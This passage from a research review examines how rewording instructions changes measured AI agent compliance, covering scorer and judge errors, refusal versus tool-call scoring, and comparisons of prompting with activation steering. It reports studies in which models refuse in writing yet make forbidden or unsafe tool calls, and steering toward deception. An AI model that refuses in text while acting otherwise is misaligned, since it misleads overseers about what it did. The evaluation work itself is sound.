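A warning in the file for a project called opshin may have led Claude Code to run the project's full set of tests less often. The warning said that the full set took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran it an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text available to consult. The average run also became about ten minutes shorter. However, Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the data, it covers a handful of tasks, and Codex took about as long in every condition. The pattern does fit the advice of Gloaguen and colleagues to limit these files to specific instructions that an agent couldn't work out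 from the code.

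## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring

A new wording can change an agent's measured compliance rate without changing what the agent does. Suppose the purchasing agent confirms an order with "Total: $480" under one wording and "The chairs came to four hundred and eighty dollars" under another. A program that searches replies for a dollar sign and a number would count the second reply as a failure. Scoring errors like this may explain much of the sensitivity researchers have reported.

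### The sceptical case

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case most strongly in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks of questions with known answers, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the way of requesting an answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer. The alternative was a model judge, a second model that checked whether the written response matched the correct answer.

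On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge, the conventional score of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

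A conventional program can also do the scoring. The one used on MATH, a benchmark of maths problems, could recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a model scored the answers.

ARC-Challenge is the most favourable example, though. For the same four models, the rank correlation rose only from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Replacing log-likelihood scoring also changed the task, because the judge assessed a written response, while the conventional method used only the probabilities of the options. Gemma-2 may really be more sensitive to a template when it can't write out an answer.

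This argument weakens the older evidence most. The 76-point difference that Sclar and colleagues found came from short classification tasks, where scoring could have had a similar effect. The argument applies less to experiments in which code checked an agent's actions. For example, McMillan's program accepted only one exact comment, but the instruction required that comment.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

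The six benchmarks test whether a model finds the right answer, not whether an agent follows a standing rule while it uses tools.

Even for questions, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, as it did when models judged texts against reordered policies. Hua and colleagues asked people to label answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. One model answered each question under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect. The share was 88% for SimpleQA and 52% for GPQA Diamond. The models always chose the most probable next token, so run-to-run noise probably explains little of the variation across templates.

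On ARC-Challenge, the share was 86%. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that 140 of them change with the template, each with an independent 50% chance of a correct answer. The standard deviation of the overall score would be

√(140 × ½ × ½) / 1,000 = 0.6 percentage points

This is close to the 0.5 points measured with the judge. The average can therefore stay almost the same even when one answer in seven depends on the template.

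That is good enough for ranking models, but not for the purchasing agent. Two wordings might have the same average compliance even though one leads the agent to reject a permitted $480 order and the other leads it to accept a forbidden $600 order.

### When the specification demands a format

A correct answer in the wrong format can stop the software that reads an agent's output. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) scored the content and format of the same outputs separately. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. For each item, they had to return a JSON object containing the category, a short passage copied from the item and three copied words or phrases. The researchers ran the original prompt and each of three rewordings three times.

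| Model and measure | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: same category as with the original | – | 94.1% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: valid output | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B: same category as with the original | – | 82.7% | 91.9% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B: valid output | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B: same category as with the original | – | 91.8% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
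| Mistral-7B: valid output | 43.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% | 40.8% |

Someone who scored only the categories would conclude that Qwen was almost unaffected by rewording. But its valid output collapsed, and noise can't explain that, since 91% of Qwen's results were either valid in all three runs of the original prompt or invalid in all three.

But the rewordings may not be fully equivalent. The original and the second rewording ask for a "list" of three phrases. The first and third rewordings leave out that word, and those are the two that made Qwen's output fail. In the paper's example, Qwen wrote the phrases one after another without the brackets that JSON requires for a list. Every version asked for JSON, so this is a real failure, but the missing word may have contributed to it. The missing word can't explain Llama's results, which were poor with the second rewording and much better with the third.

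The measure of validity was also lenient, because it left out a rule in all four prompts that prohibited any text outside the JSON object. No model followed this rule in more than 15.4% of its outputs under any prompt, so many outputs that counted as valid must have broken it. If the measure had included the rule, Qwen's spread would have been at most 14 percentage points instead of 57, because its compliance would have been low with every wording. The right measure depends on the software that receives the output, since a program that can extract the object from surrounding text needs only the lenient version.

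### A checker that misread the requests

If rewording confuses software that checks an agent's actions, a test of the whole system can make the agent itself look sensitive to wording.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had agents manage procurement projects. Users asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others that the agent had already finished. An episode succeeded only if the agent did everything it should and nothing else. In one version, the agent relied on the conversation alone. In another, a checker used a separate call to the agent's own model to identify the step each request referred to. The checker also told the agent whether to carry out the step and blocked actions that broke the rules.

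The researchers then had a different model reword the requests. Over 64 episodes, the agent's success rate without the checker rose from 41% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the checker, the rate fell from 100% to 78%.

The checker still matched 97.6% of requests to the right step. Nearly all the errors involved one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which replaced "place the main equipment order". The checker matched it to a different equipment step and wrongly reported that the work was already done or couldn't start yet, so the agent left out a step that was due. Without the checker, the agent interpreted the same phrase correctly. The system has still failed, because the user doesn't get the equipment, but making the agent less sensitive to wording wouldn't fix the problem.

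In the same experiments, the measured success rate depended on what counted as an action. Agents carried out a step by writing a line with its code and a new order number. The main scoring method counted this line as an action even when the agent quoted it while declining to act. When Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, the success rate of the agent alone on the original requests rose from 41% to 58%, a larger change than the rewording produced.

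Testing with real tool calls removed more of the apparent failures. When a user mentioned a finished step again, the smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, repeated the step in 47% of replies in the text format but only 2% when it had to call a tool. In more than half of the failures the researchers examined in the text format, the model had first written that the step was already done.

Some apparent sensitivity to position also disappeared with tools. In the text format, the smaller model's error rate rose from 34% to 53% when an instruction not to repeat the step was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. With tools, the rates were 0% and 2%. The larger model, Qwen3-235B, also made real mistakes. It repeated finished steps in 21% of replies in the text format and still in 9% with tools.

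### Written refusals and tool calls

Scoring only what an agent writes can also hide failures. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked them to take forbidden actions. Code checked every tool call. Among runs that ended with a written refusal, the share that also contained a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that stressed safety) to 79.3% (GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use).

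The researchers scored the final message, after all the tool calls, so these figures don't necessarily mean that a model refused and acted at the same moment. A model that opened patient records and then declined to share them would count as having refused in text while taking a forbidden action, even though it may have held back the data.

Prompts that stressed safety or encouraged tool use also changed the share of runs without forbidden calls, by 21 to 57 percentage points depending on the model. Code measured this change, so a judge's reaction to wording can't explain it. But the prompts asked for different behaviour, so the change doesn't show the effect of rewording the same instruction.

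Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that five open models refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when the models could use tools. The requests in the runs with tools also named specific tools to use, so both the wording and the available options changed. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a similar mismatch between chat refusals and tool calls using plain harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused less often when they had tools, and less often still when the prompt told them to act through those tools.

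Counting only forbidden calls has the same weakness as the insider-trading test, because an agent can score well by doing nothing. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's runs without forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged tool use. Most of the improvement came from runs with no tool calls, whose share rose from 7% to 35%.

### A judge's own sensitivity to wording

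To decide whether the purchasing agent avoided risk, a researcher may need a judge, and the judge follows a prompt of its own.

If every run uses the same judge prompt, the judge's sensitivity to that prompt won't by itself create a difference in scores between two versions of the agent's instructions. But many judges also receive those instructions, so rewording them changes the judge's input. Rewording can also change the agent's writing style, which the judge may grade differently.

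*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when its instructions are reworded. The researchers gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated instructions unchanged, and subtracted each judge's agreement across these repeats from its agreement across wordings.

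The average loss of agreement was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and 5.7 points when they assessed factual statements. It was 4.5 points for choosing the response people preferred and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual statements clearly exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold for a meaningful difference.

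No independent reviewer checked that the two instructions in each pair asked for the same judgement. This matters because the researchers had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one template accidentally reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" and so exaggerated the disagreement.

These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer. Checking whether an order exceeded $500 is a similarly simple comparison, but rating how well an agent avoided risk is more like rating coherence, where judges were least stable.

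Judges can also change their verdicts when the answers and instructions stay the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' stored answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the comparison with the same instructions changed 21.2% of the individual results, but the overall score moved by only about one point. With criteria that put accuracy first, 26.9% of results differed from those under the default instructions. That was 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain, although the overall score barely moved. The new criteria changed what the judge should value, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

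A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be unreliable, because it can do so by paying little attention to the grading criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria while keeping the conversations and responses the same. The judge should have reversed its verdicts, but it kept them in 83.2% of pairs in one test and 67.8% in the other. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true reversals.

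Other results are more encouraging. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that a new judge prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point but left agreement with human scores largely the same. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) used four judges to score 792 agent runs. The standard deviation between judges scoring the same run averaged 5.3 points, compared with 8.7 between repeated runs of the same task, so the agents' behaviour varied more than the judges' scoring here.

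### Telling scorer error from changed behaviour

The effect of scoring errors depends on whether they occur equally often under every wording. Let p be the true compliance rate and m the measured one. Let s be the share of compliant runs that the scorer passes, and f the share of non-compliant runs that it passes by mistake:

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the purchasing agent complies in 80% of runs under both wordings A and B, and the scorer wrongly passes 5% of noncompliant runs under each. If the scorer passes 98% of compliant runs under A but only 85% under B, because B leads the agent to phrase its confirmations unusually, the measured compliance rates are 79% and 69%. This 10-point gap comes entirely from scoring, since the agent complies equally often under both wordings.

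Scoring errors that are equally common under both wordings shrink the measured gap. If the scorer passes 90% of responses that follow the instruction (s) and 10% of those that don't (f), a true gap of 20 points is measured as 16. Better scoring can therefore increase measured sensitivity as well as reduce it.

Three checks help to separate scorer error from a change in behaviour:

1. **Check the final state and the log of actions.** For the spending limit, the order log is better evidence than the agent's last message. The final state alone isn't enough, because an agent could place a $600 order and cancel it later. The judge in *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of agent safety, receives both the record of the run and the final state. It counts an unsafe action even if the agent later completes the task properly.

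2. **Label a sample by hand.** The sample should cover every wording and include runs that the scorer passed and runs that it failed. The people labelling it shouldn't know which wording the agent received or what the scorer decided. In *BARC-Bench*, three reviewers assessed 300 runs, and the judge agreed with the majority in 90.0% of them. The reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts, though, which may have raised the agreement. The labels should also give separate estimates of s and f for each wording, since one overall figure can hide the difference that creates a false gap. The true rate is then roughly (m − f)/(s − f).

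3. **Rescore the stored runs.** The agent's behaviour is fixed in a stored run, so any change in the score must come from the scorer. A researcher can run the same judge again, then reword its instructions, then try a different scorer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) subtracts the share of verdicts that change on an identical rerun from the share that change after rewording. Yorke recommends choosing the alternative instructions in advance, repeating each one, and reporting changes in individual verdicts as well as in the overall score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge prompt with a new structure as a new measuring instrument, which needs its own validation.

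If the gap between A and B also appears in the order log or the hand labels, and is too large to be noise, the agent behaved differently under the two wordings. If it appears only under one scorer, the scorer probably caused it. If a separate checker can block actions, the researcher should also run both wordings without it. For "avoid risk", hand labels may be the best evidence. If careful people disagree about whether a run complied, the specification needs to be clearer before anyone can measure how well the agent follows it.

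## What wording variance does to comparisons between steering methods

A firm that wants its purchasing agent to be cautious can write "avoid risk" in the prompt, fine-tune the model on cautious purchases or add a vector to its activations. Researchers usually compare such methods by testing them on the same tasks and ranking them by average score. The score for prompting depends on the wording they used, so a different wording could change the ranking.

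### Where wording enters each method

With prompting, the instruction goes straight into the context, and rewording it changes what the model reads in every run.

Activation steering also starts from text. Researchers often build the vector from contrast prompts, pairs of texts of which one calls for the behaviour and the other doesn't. They run the model on n pairs and average the differences in its activations:

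vector = (1/n) × Σ (activations with the behaviour − activations without it)

To compute a steering vector for caution, researchers might use pairs of contrast prompts that begin "You are a careful buyer" and "You are a reckless buyer". Rewording the developer's instruction doesn't change the vector after that, but different contrast prompts would have produced a different vector.

Fine-tuning depends on the wording of the training examples, which another model often writes from a prompt. Under all three methods, the model reads the task text, such as a colleague's request for chairs.

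Because the methods take in wording at different points, its effects don't cancel as well as they do when two models receive the same prompt. For scores A and B measured over many wordings,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A poor prompt tends to hurt both models, so the covariance of their scores is positive. Suppose the compliance rates of models A and B each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across wordings, with a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If B is instead a fixed steering vector, rewording the instruction changes only A's score, and the standard deviation of the difference is 5 points. If the researchers also rebuild the vector from independently reworded contrast prompts, and its score varies as much as A's, that standard deviation rises to 7.1 points.

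### Targets at three levels of detail

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and activation steering on 72 targets in three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. The targets have three levels of detail. The first states what to express, such as autonomy. The second adds how to express it, for example through self-directed choices, and the third requires an exact feature, such as the word "self-authored".

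A judge gave each response 0 to 4 points for expressing the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The final score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

This penalises a method that does badly on any one of the three. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 2.0, while their ordinary average is 3.0.

The table averages the results over the three domains and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. DiffMean is the averaging method described above, and RePS trains a vector on pairs of good and bad answers.

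| Level | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples | DiffMean | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what to express | 2.85 | 3.14 | 2.79 | 2.89 |
| 2: how to express it | 3.06 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| 3: exact feature | 2.98 | 3.20 | 0.13 | 1.31 |

At the third level, prompting leads by far more than the difference between the two prompts. This makes sense because a prompt can contain the required word, while a steering vector has to make the model produce it without the word appearing in the text. The purchasing agent's $500 limit is similar to a target at this level.

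"Avoid risk" is closer to the first level, where Xu and colleagues conclude that activation steering can match or even beat prompting. On average, RePS scored 0.04 points higher than the prompt without examples but 0.25 lower than the prompt with examples, so which method scores higher depends on the prompt. The ranking changed in the same way, with wider gaps, for second-level personality targets in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the prompt without examples scored 2.70, DiffMean 3.07, RePS 3.16 and the prompt with examples 3.46.

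The examples add information, so the second prompt isn't a paraphrase of the first. But they came from the same 70 training pairs per target that were available for building the vectors, so including a few in the prompt arguably makes the comparison fairer.

### Fifty behaviours and one template

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie. Their prompts all used one template, "You are [persona description]", followed by the question. For each steering vector, they wrote five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined them with 20 questions. A judge scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

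| Type of behaviour | Prompting | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering works for a model's general dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that an impersonation needs. Steering's losses of 22 and 38 points support the claim about impersonation. The claim about dispositions rests on leads of 2 and 3 points over a single prompt template, and the personality category contains only five traits. The steering vectors also averaged over several phrasings of each behaviour, which should cancel some of the quirks of individual phrasings, while prompting had no such averaging.

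The template may also suit some behaviours better than others, since "You are Marie Curie" is a more natural instruction than one telling a model that it is sycophancy. Steering raised the score for hallucination, meaning invented facts, by more than 60 points relative to prompting. A model trained to be accurate might resist a request to invent facts, and a differently worded request could have narrowed that gap.

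Steering also made the answers worse. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials, with steering strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include strengths that no developer would use. The methods section lists fine-tuning as a third approach, but the paper gives no results for it.

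### An agent's first decision and the rest of the task

Both of those studies scored single responses. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that must choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining because no tool fits. One of the steering methods it tested uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction in which activations vary. On Qwen3-8B, this method made the right choice in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for prompting, but achieved a successful follow-up in only 16.3%, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

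The 1.5-point lead on the first decision is small enough that chance or a different prompt could remove it. If the test had 400 cases, which would fit the percentages, the lead would be six cases. Prompting's lead of about 8 points on the follow-up is harder to explain by chance. Prompting also did better than every steering method on follow-ups and on instruction following in all three models that Cai and colleagues tested.

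One test of instruction following used 1,014 questions, each with an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations with and without the instruction, and it then had to produce the same behaviour on questions without the instruction. A vector built this way could also capture any peculiarity in how the model reacts to the instruction's wording.

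### Two prompts in SteerScope

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SteerScope, the broadest of these comparisons, to test 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary questions. They scored how clearly the answers expressed the concept, from 0 to 2, and measured 11 side effects, including loss of accuracy in maths and weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

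They conclude that no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than their main prompting method without also causing larger side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's A-PSR, which trains a steering intervention to imitate a prompt, came closest. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but worsened the 11 other measures by an average of 11% and 12% of their range, respectively.

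Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the side effects to check that this conclusion didn't depend on counting them all equally. In more than 99.8% of draws from a uniform distribution, no other method beat the main prompt on both concept expression and side effects. This is good evidence that the choice of weights matters little, but the check didn't vary the prompt.

SteerScope includes two prompting methods. In the main one, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a separate prompt for each concept, which could include examples. The other used a fixed sentence telling the model it "must answer the question with content related to" the concept, even if the result made no sense. In a test with 50 concepts and 20 English questions for each, these methods produced the following gains over the unsteered model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency.

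| Method | 2B: concept | 2B: overall | 9B: concept | 9B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by DeepSeek | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

LoReFT learns to edit activations at several layers. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights.

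On the smaller model's overall score, prompting would rank third if only DeepSeek's prompts were tested, and seventh if only the fixed sentence were tested. On the larger model's concept score, the fixed sentence beat every other method, while DeepSeek's prompts scored below seven activation steering methods.

The fixed sentence had a high concept score, but on the larger model it lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.51 points out of 2, compared with 0.04 for DeepSeek's prompts, so the two kinds of prompt had similar overall scores. A more insistent prompt seems to act like a higher steering strength, producing more of the target behaviour but less relevant answers. Researchers who report only one prompt therefore show only one point on prompting's trade-off between target behaviour and relevance, even if they show the whole curve for activation steering.

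### A sensitivity score of zero

SteerScope also measures sample sensitivity, on which both prompting methods scored 0.0000. This measure doesn't involve rewording anything, so the scores don't show that prompting is stable when the wording changes.

Yang and colleagues built each method's intervention five times for each concept, using a different set of 24 training examples each time. They calculated the standard deviation of the five overall gains and averaged it over the concepts. Prompting doesn't use the training examples, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so the five runs repeated the same calculation and the standard deviation was 0.0000. A method that picks a ready-made feature from a sparse autoencoder also had a standard deviation of 0.0000 on the smaller model, where its average gain was only 0.03.

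The same table allows a rough estimate of how much prompting varied between the two prompts. On the smaller model, DeepSeek's prompts produced an average gain of 0.785 and the fixed sentence 0.620. The standard deviation of two values is their difference divided by √2. The average difference for individual concepts, ignoring its sign, must be at least as large as the difference between the averages, so

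sensitivity to the choice of prompt ≥ (0.785 − 0.620) / √2 ≈ 0.117

This is almost the same as A-PSR's sensitivity to its training examples (0.119), which only two other methods exceeded. The estimate comes from just two prompts, which differ in more than wording, so it doesn't measure wording variance. But it shows that the zero reflects what the researchers chose to vary.

On the larger model, the two prompts produced almost identical average gains of 1.062 and 1.061. The minimum is therefore close to zero, but we can learn little from it because large differences in opposite directions on individual concepts would cancel out in the averages.

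Using only 24 examples also put the trained methods at a disadvantage. On the larger model, LoRA's overall gain was 0.09 in this test but 0.69 in the main set-up, which used 144 examples and sampled answers randomly. The amount of training data can decide which method wins. On the larger model, A-PSR beat both prompting methods with 144 examples but lost to both with 24.

### How contrast prompts change a vector

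The wording that matters for a steering vector is the wording of the contrast prompts used to build it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B using seven types of contrast prompt. The types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or a filled-in answer. The test questions were all multiple choice in the same format.

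Vectors from all seven prompt types moved the model towards the intended answers on average, and no type was clearly better than the others. However, vectors from the same examples but different prompt types often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

It may seem odd that almost perpendicular vectors can work equally well. One possible explanation is that every vector contains the same useful part along with a part that has nothing to do with the behaviour. If two vectors have the same length and their irrelevant parts have nothing in common, then

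cosine similarity = (length of the shared part)² / (length of the whole vector)²

With a similarity of 0.07, the shared part would be only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The rest would change the model in unintended ways that depend on the contrast prompts. Two vectors could then have the same effect on caution but different side effects. Braun and colleagues didn't measure side effects, but they recommend testing how the prompts affect performance on unrelated tasks.

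They also found that steering made the intended answer less likely, relative to the alternative, for about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. These figures count even tiny shifts in the wrong direction, so they don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong. A vector with random effects would move half the questions the wrong way, so for the worst behaviours, steering did no better than chance at moving answers in the intended direction.

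SteerScope used 24 training examples, so these results help to interpret its sensitivity scores. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors built from different samples with the same prompt type varied so much that the variation hid the differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, the vectors were nearly identical, with a similarity above 0.99. Resampling the examples in a study with that much data would therefore reveal almost no variation, even if a different kind of contrast prompt would have produced a very different vector. However, the results come from one older model and one simple steering method, and the seven prompt types differ in structure, so they show less about the effect of replacing a word with a synonym.

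### Unequal tuning

Researchers often adjust the strength of a vector until it works well, but test prompting with whatever prompt they started with:

| Comparison | Prompting | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two versions, with and without examples | Best strength for each target, chosen on separate questions |
| Bas and Novak | One template | Strengths from 1 to 20 |
| Yang and colleagues | Two methods, one setting each | Up to 14 strengths per method, with the best chosen on the evaluation questions |

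Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing strengths on the evaluation questions may make the results look slightly too good. The lack of a similar search over prompts is a larger problem. If compliance rates across prompts for a behaviour roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 14 randomly chosen prompts would beat the average one by about 8.5 points. The real gain might be smaller because the prompts in these studies were not random. SteerScope's template for writing prompts came from AxBench, an earlier benchmark, whose designers may already have refined it.

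Fan and colleagues' comparison of steering vectors with labels such as "slightly risky" had the same imbalance.

Activation steering may also have been under-tuned in other ways. Bas and Novak changed the activations at only one layer and suggest that other layers might suit some behaviours better. Xu and colleagues never selected a strength above 8 for DiffMean, but they selected exactly 8 for many first-level targets. If 8 was the highest value they tried, a stronger vector might have done better.

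On balance, the extra search favours activation steering. Prompting's wins are therefore more convincing, since a better prompt would probably have widened them, and activation steering's narrow wins are less convincing.

### Reversals between methods and between models

In both sets of results above, the choice of prompt changed which of two methods did better. The researchers don't present these as rank reversals, but the reversals follow from their figures. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, LoRA had a smaller overall gain than DeepSeek's prompts but a larger one than the fixed sentence.

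None of these reversals came from a strict paraphrase, since the prompts differed in their examples, their insistence or both. The closest thing to a paraphrase in these results is a translation of the task. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the overall gains for the smaller model:

| Method | English | Average of the other four languages |
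|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by DeepSeek | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.36 |

LoReFT was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's prompts in English but well behind in the other languages. RePS was likewise just ahead of the fixed sentence in English and far behind it in the others. The English leads are small and might be due to chance. Most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly after translation, but their answers became less relevant to the question, so measuring only concept expression would have missed most of the change.

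On the larger model, A-PSR outperformed both prompting methods in every column. Translation also changes more than a paraphrase does, because a model may be weaker in one language than another. These reversals therefore don't show that rewording an English request would have the same effect.

The household-chores study came closer to testing this, but it compared two kinds of fine-tuning. Rewording the instructions erased the lead that one kind had over the other but did not clearly reverse it.

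Reversals between models are a separate issue. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as participants in 12 published psychology and economics experiments. They tested four setups: no persona, an instruction to play a participant, demographic details, and a full backstory. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the conclusions agreed with those from human participants.

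Without a persona, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.54 and GPT-5 Nano 0.52. With a backstory, Gemini scored 0.48 and GPT-5 Nano 0.59. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the set-up, but these scores are not evidence of whether prompting is better than fine-tuning or a steering vector.

In the same study, changing the prompt design moved a model's score by 0.06 on average, with a range from 0.01 (Qwen 3 Next) to 0.11 (GPT-OSS-120B). No design was best for every model. The backstory scored highest in four models and lowest in two. These designs give the model different information, so the differences between them are method effects. Before recommending a design, a researcher would need to know how far the score moves when someone rewords the same backstory.

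### Comparing the lead with the wording range

The lead of one method over another means little if it is smaller than the range of scores that different wordings of the same instruction produce. None of these results gives that range for strict paraphrases, but the gap between two prompts can serve as a rough substitute. In each row of this table, both figures are on the same scale:

| Result | Lead | Gap between the two prompts tested |
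|---|---|---|
| Exact features: prompt without examples ahead of RePS | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| General targets: RePS ahead of prompt without examples | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| SteerScope, 2B, overall: A-PSR ahead of DeepSeek's prompts | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| SteerScope, 9B, overall: A-PSR ahead of DeepSeek's prompts | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The first result is secure by this standard, but the second could easily change with the prompt. In the third and fourth, the same method leads on both models, but its lead exceeds the gap between prompts only on the larger model.

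Two prompts give a poor estimate of the full range. If the two were a random sample of suitable prompts, a third random prompt would fall outside their range two times out of three. The gaps may also overstate wording variance, because the prompts differ in content as well as phrasing. Estimating wording variance directly would require several checked paraphrases of the instruction and, for a steering vector, of its contrast prompts.

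For the purchasing agent, these studies support stating the $500 limit in words and backing it up with code, instead of conveying it with a vector. They don't establish whether a prompt or a vector would make the agent more reliably cautious. The two methods' results for general targets and personality traits are too close to show which is better, and no study here compared them on an agent that had to avoid risk over a series of purchases.

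## How to design a comparison that another team can reproduce

Suppose two teams test whether a prompt or a steering vector makes the purchasing agent more cautious. They use the same model, tasks and scorer, but each team writes its own version of the specification. If the two versions affect the agent differently enough, the teams can reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake. To avoid this, each team has to test several wordings and include the variation between them in its margin of error.

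### Wordings as a sample

A team that wants to draw a conclusion about prompting in general can treat its wording as one sample from all the texts a competent author might have written for the same requirements. The compliance rate measured for that wording then has three parts: the method's average across all such texts, how far this wording falls above or below that average, and run-to-run noise.

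Let σ_w² be the wording variance and σ_r² the variance of a single run around the true rate for its wording. Averaging R runs of one wording divides the noise by R but leaves the wording's own deviation unchanged. Averaging over W independently drawn wordings divides both by W:

variance of the mean = σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(W × R)

R appears only in the second term, so with one wording and unlimited runs, the variance is still σ_w². The team has measured the rate for that wording very precisely but knows no more about other wordings.

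The formula comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on things like the choice of rater or test question. The formula assumes that the wordings are independent, so ten rewrites of one text by the same model provide less information than ten independent wordings. A sample would be better if several people or models each wrote the specification from a list of its requirements, without seeing the other versions.

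### An invented comparison

In this invented example, method A has a true average compliance rate of 70% and method B has one of 74%. The standard deviation across wordings is 8 percentage points for both, so σ_w² is 64 squared points. Each method gets 200 runs and uses its own wordings.

A single pass-or-fail run has a total variance of p(1 − p), which is 2,100 squared points for A and 1,924 for B. Subtracting the 64 that belong to wording leaves run variances of 2,036 and 1,860. With one wording per method, the variance of the difference between them is

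64 + 2,036/200 + 64 + 1,860/200 ≈ 147

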